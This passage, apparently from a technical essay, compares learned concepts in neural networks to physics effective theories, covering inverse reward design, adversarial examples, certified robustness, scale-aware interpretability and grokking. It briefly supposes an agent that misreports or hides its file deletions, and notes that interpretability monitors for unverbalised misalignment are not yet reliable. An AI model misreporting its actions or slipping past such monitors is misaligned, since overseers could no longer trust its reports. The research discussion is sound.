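Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this rule in inverse reward design, which they introduced in 2017. Their agent treats the reward its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted in the conditions they had in mind, not as a complete definition. If the designers pictured only grass and dirt, and their reward ignores lava, the agent can't tell from that reward whether it should cross lava.

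Suppose that a route across lava takes 10 steps, a route around it takes 16, and each step gives a reward of −1. Under one compatible reward function the lava is harmless, and under another crossing it gives an additional −100. In the worst case, the total reward is −110 for crossing and −16 for going around, so an agent that plans for the worst case goes around. If it had instead averaged over the two reward functions and given the second a 1% probability, the expected reward for crossing would have been −11, and it would have crossed. The cautious agent takes six extra steps whenever the unfamiliar ground is harmless.

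An agent that plans for the worst compatible reward loses more when every route crosses something new. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change which choices it recommends, but it can change which reward is worst, so the agent has to measure all the rewards against a common baseline. If the baseline is standing still, and every possible move is worse than that under some compatible reward, the agent will never move.

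The rule also depends on which rewards are in the set C. If C leaves out the reward people want, the agent may confidently do something terrible. But if C includes every reward that fits the training data, any new action will be a disaster under some of them, so someone has to decide which candidates are reasonable.

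## How far the physics analogy holds

One can set out the comparison between learned concepts and effective theories as an argument with four premises:

1. A learned concept is a compressed description that fits some range of conditions.
2. The description omits variables that were constant or unimportant in that range.
3. Some of those variables matter elsewhere.
4. Some measurable parameter shows how near that point is.

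The first three could all be true without anyone knowing where a concept fails. The fourth makes breakdown scales useful. A physicist who applies Fermi's theory at 40 GeV can compare that energy with the estimated breakdown scale and work out the likely error before doing an experiment.

### Compression and omission

A network doesn't have to compress its training data to fit it. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and all the labels fit in about 21 kilobytes. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes up 4 megabytes, so it has ample room to memorise the labels. The evidence for compression is accuracy on new photographs, because memorising the training labels would not improve it.

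Even a network that generalises may not contain a single description. *Renormalization Redux*, an essay on applying the physics of fields to the insides of networks, likens networks to large collections of shallow rules of thumb rather than exact programs. A stop-sign detector might combine rules about colour, shape and lettering. Darkness would disable the colour rule and snow would disable the lettering rule, so the detector would have several limits and might keep working beyond some of them.

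Omission also works differently in networks. A physicist who leaves the W boson out of Fermi's theory keeps its low-energy effect in the constant G, but training can leave a variable's effect undetermined. If an input is always 1 in training, a linear model can raise that input's weight and lower the bias by the same amount without changing its predictions on the training data. A model trained only on squares can likewise trade the weight for length off against the weight for width. Penalizing only the constant input's weight would push it to zero, which amounts to omitting the variable. The premise about omission is therefore true of some training methods and not others.

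Some neglected variables clearly matter outside the training distribution. Brightness, the position of a coin and the length of a text have all caused failures. But a missing variable does not explain every failure. A network trained on squares receives both length and width and may still combine them wrongly on other rectangles. In the case of the partly sentient teddy bears, people could know all the facts and still have no agreed answer.

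### What a breakdown estimate needs

Physicists can work out where a theory stops being valid using the theory itself, because their theories have a natural scale, mostly local interactions, known symmetries and corrections of comparable form. Neural networks have only partial substitutes for these properties.

Energy orders the terms of Fermi's theory. For networks, *Renormalization Redux* lists at least three scales of interest: width (units per layer), depth (number of layers) and some characteristic scale of the data. It adds that how these relate in real networks is unclear. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, have the most obvious scale, the noise level. At high noise only the overall composition survives, and textures and edges appear as the noise falls. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues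 (2026) call diffusion models a prime example of behaviour like that of a physical theory at changing scales, though they add that the parallel is neither complete nor exact. A language model has no equivalent of the noise level. It tracks grammar within a sentence, and topic and speaker across long stretches of text, and these need not lie on one scale.

Locality means that things interact mainly with their neighbours, which is why physicists can safely average over small regions. Text often breaks this rule. If a document opens with "Every statement below is false", that sentence changes how to read one a hundred pages later. Greenspan and colleagues suggest several meanings of "near" for a network, such as neighbouring pixels, or inputs that the network represents similarly. They warn that the wrong choice could produce cryptic descriptions in which everything depends on everything else.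 This happens in physics too, where removing alternate magnets from a two-dimensional grid gives an exact description of the rest, but one in which distant magnets interact.

Physicists know from symmetry that the series for sound waves has no odd powers. Networks also have exact symmetries, but many of them concern only how we write the network down. If an engineer multiplies the bias and all the weights going into a ReLU by ten, and divides the weights coming out of it by ten, the network still computes the same function. This symmetry doesn't help us predict how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. A more useful symmetry would be a change to the input that shouldn't change the answer. For example, paraphrasing a true sentence should leave it true, but nobody has a complete list of such changes for truth, let alone for kindness.

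There is a real series of corrections in the theory of wide networks. Over many random choices of starting weights, the outputs of a very wide network follow a bell curve closely, and the departures from it form a series. Greenspan and colleagues describe a version by Halverson, Maiti and Stoner in which a term that multiplies r outputs together carries the factor

1/N^(r/2 − 1),

where N is the width. For a network 1,000 units wide, the term with four outputs has a factor of one thousandth and the term with six has a factor of one millionth. This is power counting in much the physicist's sense.

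However, the series describes the network, not the range of inputs on which its concepts hold. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), Roberts, Yaida and Hanin use a similar expansion in the ratio of depth to width. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and is 768 units wide, so its ratio is 0.016 whether the input is English or a language absent from its training data. The simple powers of N also assume that weights are independent, but training makes them depend on one another. In the simplest infinitely wide limit, the network cannot learn new features, so the concepts of interest appear only in the corrections to that limit. *Renormalization Redux* reports that including corrections improved predictions for networks trained on handwritten digits, but expresses doubt that this will carry over to models that need richer learning.

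One could instead expand the network's output as a series in the input, around a typical training example. This fails for a ReLU network because the output is piecewise linear. Every term after the linear one is exactly zero, and the series is exact until the next kink, where the slope changes, so its terms can't show where it will stop being accurate.

### Tiny changes with large effects

In a good effective theory, a slight change in fine detail has a slight effect. The hardest case for the analogy is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that a network had labelled a panda with 57.7% confidence. They changed each colour value by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The network then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence,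 although a person would see no difference.

Their explanation is that many tiny effects add up. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n colour values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, then changing every value by 0.007 in the direction that raises the score adds 0.00007n to it. If the directions are random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically changes by only 0.00007√n.

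| Colour values in the image | Typical change in score, random directions | Change in score, chosen directions |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 3,072 | 0.004 | 0.2 |
| 150,528 | 0.03 | 10.5 |

For the largest image, the deliberate change shifts the score 388 times as much as a typical random one. If the score is a logit, that shift multiplies the odds of the wrong label by about 36,000. An engineer who tested this classifier only with random noise would conclude that pixel changes of this size don't matter. Physicists can usually rely on small effects cancelling out because nothing coordinates the motion of atoms to make a theory of sound fail, whereas an attacker, or an optimiser searching for high scores, does coordinate the changes to the pixels.

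However, the fine patterns, though invisible to people, carry information about real photographs, and networks use it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered training photographs slightly so that a network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class. They relabelled each photograph with that class and trained a new network on the result. About nine in ten of the labels would look wrong to a person, but the new network still classified 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

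I take this to mean that adversarial examples rule out one kind of parameter and leave others open.

Visual size is a poor guide to how much a pattern affects a network's output. Ranking features by their influence on the output would put these patterns near the top, but the list of influential features may be very long.

One existing method even gives a guaranteed limit of a narrow kind. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an input and return the commonest answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and one answer wins with probability p, that answer cannot change within a distance of

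σΦ⁻¹(p)

from the original input, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the distance is 1.16. Adding noise washes out fine detail, so this is a form of coarse-graining with a proof attached.

For 49% of ImageNet test images, the smoothed classifier was right and its answer provably stayed the same under any change within a distance of 0.5. If all 150,528 colour values in an image change equally, that distance allows each to change by 0.0013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Darkening every value by 0.3 is a distance of 116, so the proof does not cover a change in lighting like nightfall. The proof also shows only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct.

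### Candidate parameters

Distance from the training data is the obvious candidate for an expansion parameter, but it has no agreed unit. The rescaled ReLU has activations ten times larger and leaves every output unchanged, so which of two inputs is farther away can depend on which of two identically behaving networks is used to measure the distance. Mahalanobis distance removes that ambiguity, but it still misses changes that the network's features do not encode, as the detector failures showed. In the experiments by Li, Dai and colleagues, distance predicted fairly well how the effects of harmful training faded. It may therefore serve as a local rule of thumb, provided someone checks it against outcomes in each new setting.

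KL divergence from the starting policy measures how much a model's behaviour has changed, but not whether the change matters. Suppose a model writes "colour" and "color" equally often, and calls a doubtful bridge safe and unsafe equally often. If it is then trained to always write "colour" and always call the bridge safe, the divergence is the same for both choices. This is one reason researchers have to refit over-optimisation curves for each set-up.

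A more technical proposal uses the spectrum of a kernel, a function that scores how closely two inputs are linked. In the neural tangent kernel, the score reflects how much a small training step on one input would change the network's output on the other. The scores for many pairs of inputs determine a set of modes, which are patterns of output across the inputs. Each mode has an eigenvalue that shows how readily the network learns it.

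Greenspan and colleagues describe work by Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel in which the amount of data sets a cutoff on these modes. In regression with a fixed kernel, the share of a mode that the model learns is roughly

λ/(λ + σ²/n),

where λ is the eigenvalue, σ² the variance of the noise and n the number of examples. With σ² = 1 and n = 1,000, the model learns 99% of a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.1, half of one at 0.001 and 1% of one at 0.00001. Howard and colleagues remove the unlearnable modes step by step and treat their effect as extra noise. The approach predicts how error falls with more data on many real datasets.

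This is a real cutoff that researchers can calculate from measurable quantities, but the eigenvalues depend on how the training inputs vary. With a simple linear kernel, a variable's eigenvalue is proportional to its variance. If the variable has a standard deviation of 0.01 in training and 3 in use, its eigenvalue is 90,000 times smaller in training than it would be in use. A mode can fall below the cutoff because its variable barely varies in training, and the model can then make large errors when that variable varies more in use.

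*Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post that reports no experiments, proposes using a gap in the spectrum to find the right level of description. It turns the kernel into a random walk that steps more often between closely linked inputs, and looks for groups that the walk rarely leaves. An eigenvalue λ of the walk corresponds to a time of −1/ln λ steps. If the eigenvalues are 1, 0.99, 0.98, 0.5 and 0.45, the first time is infinite and the others are about 100, 50, 1.4 and 1.3 steps. The large gap between 50 and 1.4 steps suggests three groups. If there is no gap, the method at least shows that no coarse description is trustworthy.

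The post acknowledges that turning a fixed kernel into a walk is a modelling choice. A more basic difficulty is that the gap describes only the inputs used to calculate it. It can show that a network sorts those inputs into three well-separated groups, but not how much a new input can differ from them before the grouping stops applying.

### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues have the most developed programme for bringing these ideas to AI safety. They want interpretability tools that track how features combine at different resolutions and bound the influence of whatever the tools discard. They do not claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense used in field theory.

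A renormalisation step has two parts. Coarse-graining removes the finest detail, and rescaling adjusts what remains so that it still predicts the right measurements. Consider a row of tiny magnets that each point up or down, with a coupling K that measures how strongly neighbours tend to align. Removing every second magnet leaves a sparser row with a new coupling K′, where

tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

If the coupling K between neighbouring magnets starts at 1, repeated coarse-graining reduces it to 0.66, 0.35 and then 0.11. Magnets that are far apart are therefore nearly independent, whatever the exact coupling between neighbours. A direction in the space of couplings is called irrelevant if it shrinks under coarse-graining, as K does here, and relevant if it grows.

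In a network, one could coarse-grain the words, weights, activations or data. Whether a feature is relevant depends on the behaviour of interest and the error someone will accept. An implicit cutoff is the finest structure that the trained network resolves, given its data, architecture and training. An explicit cutoff is set by an analyst's tool, for example by the number of features in a sparse autoencoder. A small autoencoder may have one feature for scientists, while a larger one has separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues want the explicit cutoff to be no finer than the implicit one, so that the tool does not add detail that the network never learned.

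Interpretability tools can show structure that isn't there. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) take the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. They point to similar results in AI, where probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives. A gap in a spectrum would be more convincing if the same calculation on an untrained network showed no gap.

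The guarantee that Greenspan and colleagues seek is that, given the coarse description, changes confined to the irrelevant directions cannot move a chosen observable X by more than ε. With c for the coarse variables and f and f′ for any two permitted settings of the fine ones, this is

|X(c, f) − X(c, f′)| ≤ ε.

X might be the probability that a model reveals a password, and ε might be 0.001. The permitted settings should include rare and catastrophic ones, so testing an average case is not enough.

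Such a guarantee could supply the missing parameter. If X changes by at most 0.01 for each unit of movement in the irrelevant directions, and the tolerance is 0.05, the description stays within tolerance for five units. But researchers can measure the rate of change only on inputs they have, and would have to prove that it stays low further out. The guarantee also assumes that the coarse variables c stay fixed. A new kind of request may change them, and the inequality does not establish that the coarse description is right for their new values.

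Greenspan and colleagues also warn of what physicists call a dangerously irrelevant variable, which shrinks under coarse-graining but still determines large-scale behaviour. In a simple model of a magnet, the energy at magnetisation m is −m² + um⁴. The energy is lowest at m = 1/√(2u), which is about 7 when u is 0.01 and about 71 when u is 0.0001. Dropping u because it is tiny leaves the energy with no minimum.

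So far the programme is mostly a proposal. It leaves to future work both a toy model that shows how features combine across scales and a general tool for real networks. The results it builds on mainly concern networks at their random starting weights, very wide networks, linear networks and artificial data. Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous separation of scales in toy models first, and accept that guarantees may weaken in realistic settings or require too much computation for the leading models. They regard a probabilistic bound as more achievable than a strict one. Judging by how much random and deliberate changes to images differ, a probabilistic bound would leave out much of what an attacker can do.

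Researchers can already test a proposed separation by disturbing the discarded directions and measuring X. A large effect refutes the separation. Small effects in every test support it but don't prove a bound, since a better search might find a disturbance with a larger effect.

The leading interpretability teams have moved towards nearer-term goals. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. This has proven difficult, and the team now favours work likely to help safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misalignment that they do not put into words. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

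The scale-aware programme exists partly to avoid needing a complete account of the network, so the difficulty of producing one does not refute it. A theory of sound likewise works without following every atom. But a bound on everything left out is a claim about the whole network, and may be as hard to establish as a complete account. Monitors can be useful without any proof about what they miss, though Lindsey does not consider Anthropic's monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

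Cammarata (2026) is more hopeful about understanding the parts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are legible building blocks. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret. That rose to 99% to 100% with later improvements to the architecture, without any change in model size or training data. If this holds widely, researchers may already have the degrees of freedom that a physicist's recipe starts with. They would still need a way to order the terms and estimate the remainder.

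### Theories of learning

Some researchers have built effective theories of the training process, which is a different project. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) presents one for grokking, a jump in generalisation that comes long after a network has fit its training examples. The theory leaves out most of the network and describes only the vectors that represent its inputs, as if they were particles pulling on one another.

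For addition, the pull comes from pairs with the same sum. Since 0 + 3 = 1 + 2, training tends to make E₀ + E₃ equal E₁ + E₂, where Eᵢ is the vector for the number i. That condition alone allows the uneven positions 0, 1, 5 and 6. Adding the conditions from 0 + 2 = 1 + 1 and 1 + 3 = 2 + 2 forces the four vectors to be evenly spaced, and a network with evenly spaced vectors can correctly add pairs that were not in its training data. Researchers can therefore use the theory to estimate how much data the network needs before it generalises.

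*GenEFT* (Baek, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) extends this approach to networks that learn relations in graphs. It also treats representations as interacting particles, and uses this model to explain why some combinations of learning rates lead to generalisation and others to overfitting.

A theory of learning is valid over a range of training set-ups, described by quantities such as the amount of data and the learning rate, while a concept is valid over a range of inputs. A theory of grokking could accurately predict when a network learns to add the numbers from 0 to 9 without predicting what the network does with 10, for which it has no trained vector. The success of theories of learning is therefore no evidence that the concepts inside the network are themselves effective theories. A theory of learning could still help indirectly, by predicting which of several aliased concepts a training method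 will produce.

### Whether values have an observable

Every error estimate in physics refers to a measurable quantity, such as a cross-section or a decay rate. Anyone who measures it properly gets the same number, within a known uncertainty. For a value such as fairness, the nearest equivalents are people's choices and judgements, which have limited precision.

If each person gives the majority's answer to a question 85% of the time, two people chosen at random agree about 75% of the time. A model that always gives the majority's answer will disagree with a given person on 15% of questions, and only information about that person can lower the figure. In unfamiliar cases people may split evenly, which would raise the figure to 50%. People's answers are therefore a less reliable measure of the model in the cases where someone wants to test it.

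Designers can avoid some of this by choosing narrower observables. One example is whether an agent that has deleted a file reports the deletion when asked, which is a matter of fact. Designers can state a tolerance, such as one false report in 10,000, and the range of tasks over which it should hold, so this behaviour can have a regime of validity in the full sense. Greenspan and colleagues mean observables of this general type when they mention probes of safety-relevant behaviour. But narrowing the observable makes the error measurable by leaving out part of the value, since an agent could report every deletion and still mislead people in other ways.

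People could at least measure how stable their own judgements about the value as a whole are. They might ask the same question in several wordings, about increasingly unfamiliar cases, and record how often the answers change. If 2% changed in ordinary cases, 10% in odd ones and 25% in very odd ones, the trend would give some warning of where the human concept stops applying. The earlier measurements would give no warning if the answers stayed stable until the first case like the teddy bears and then became inconsistent.
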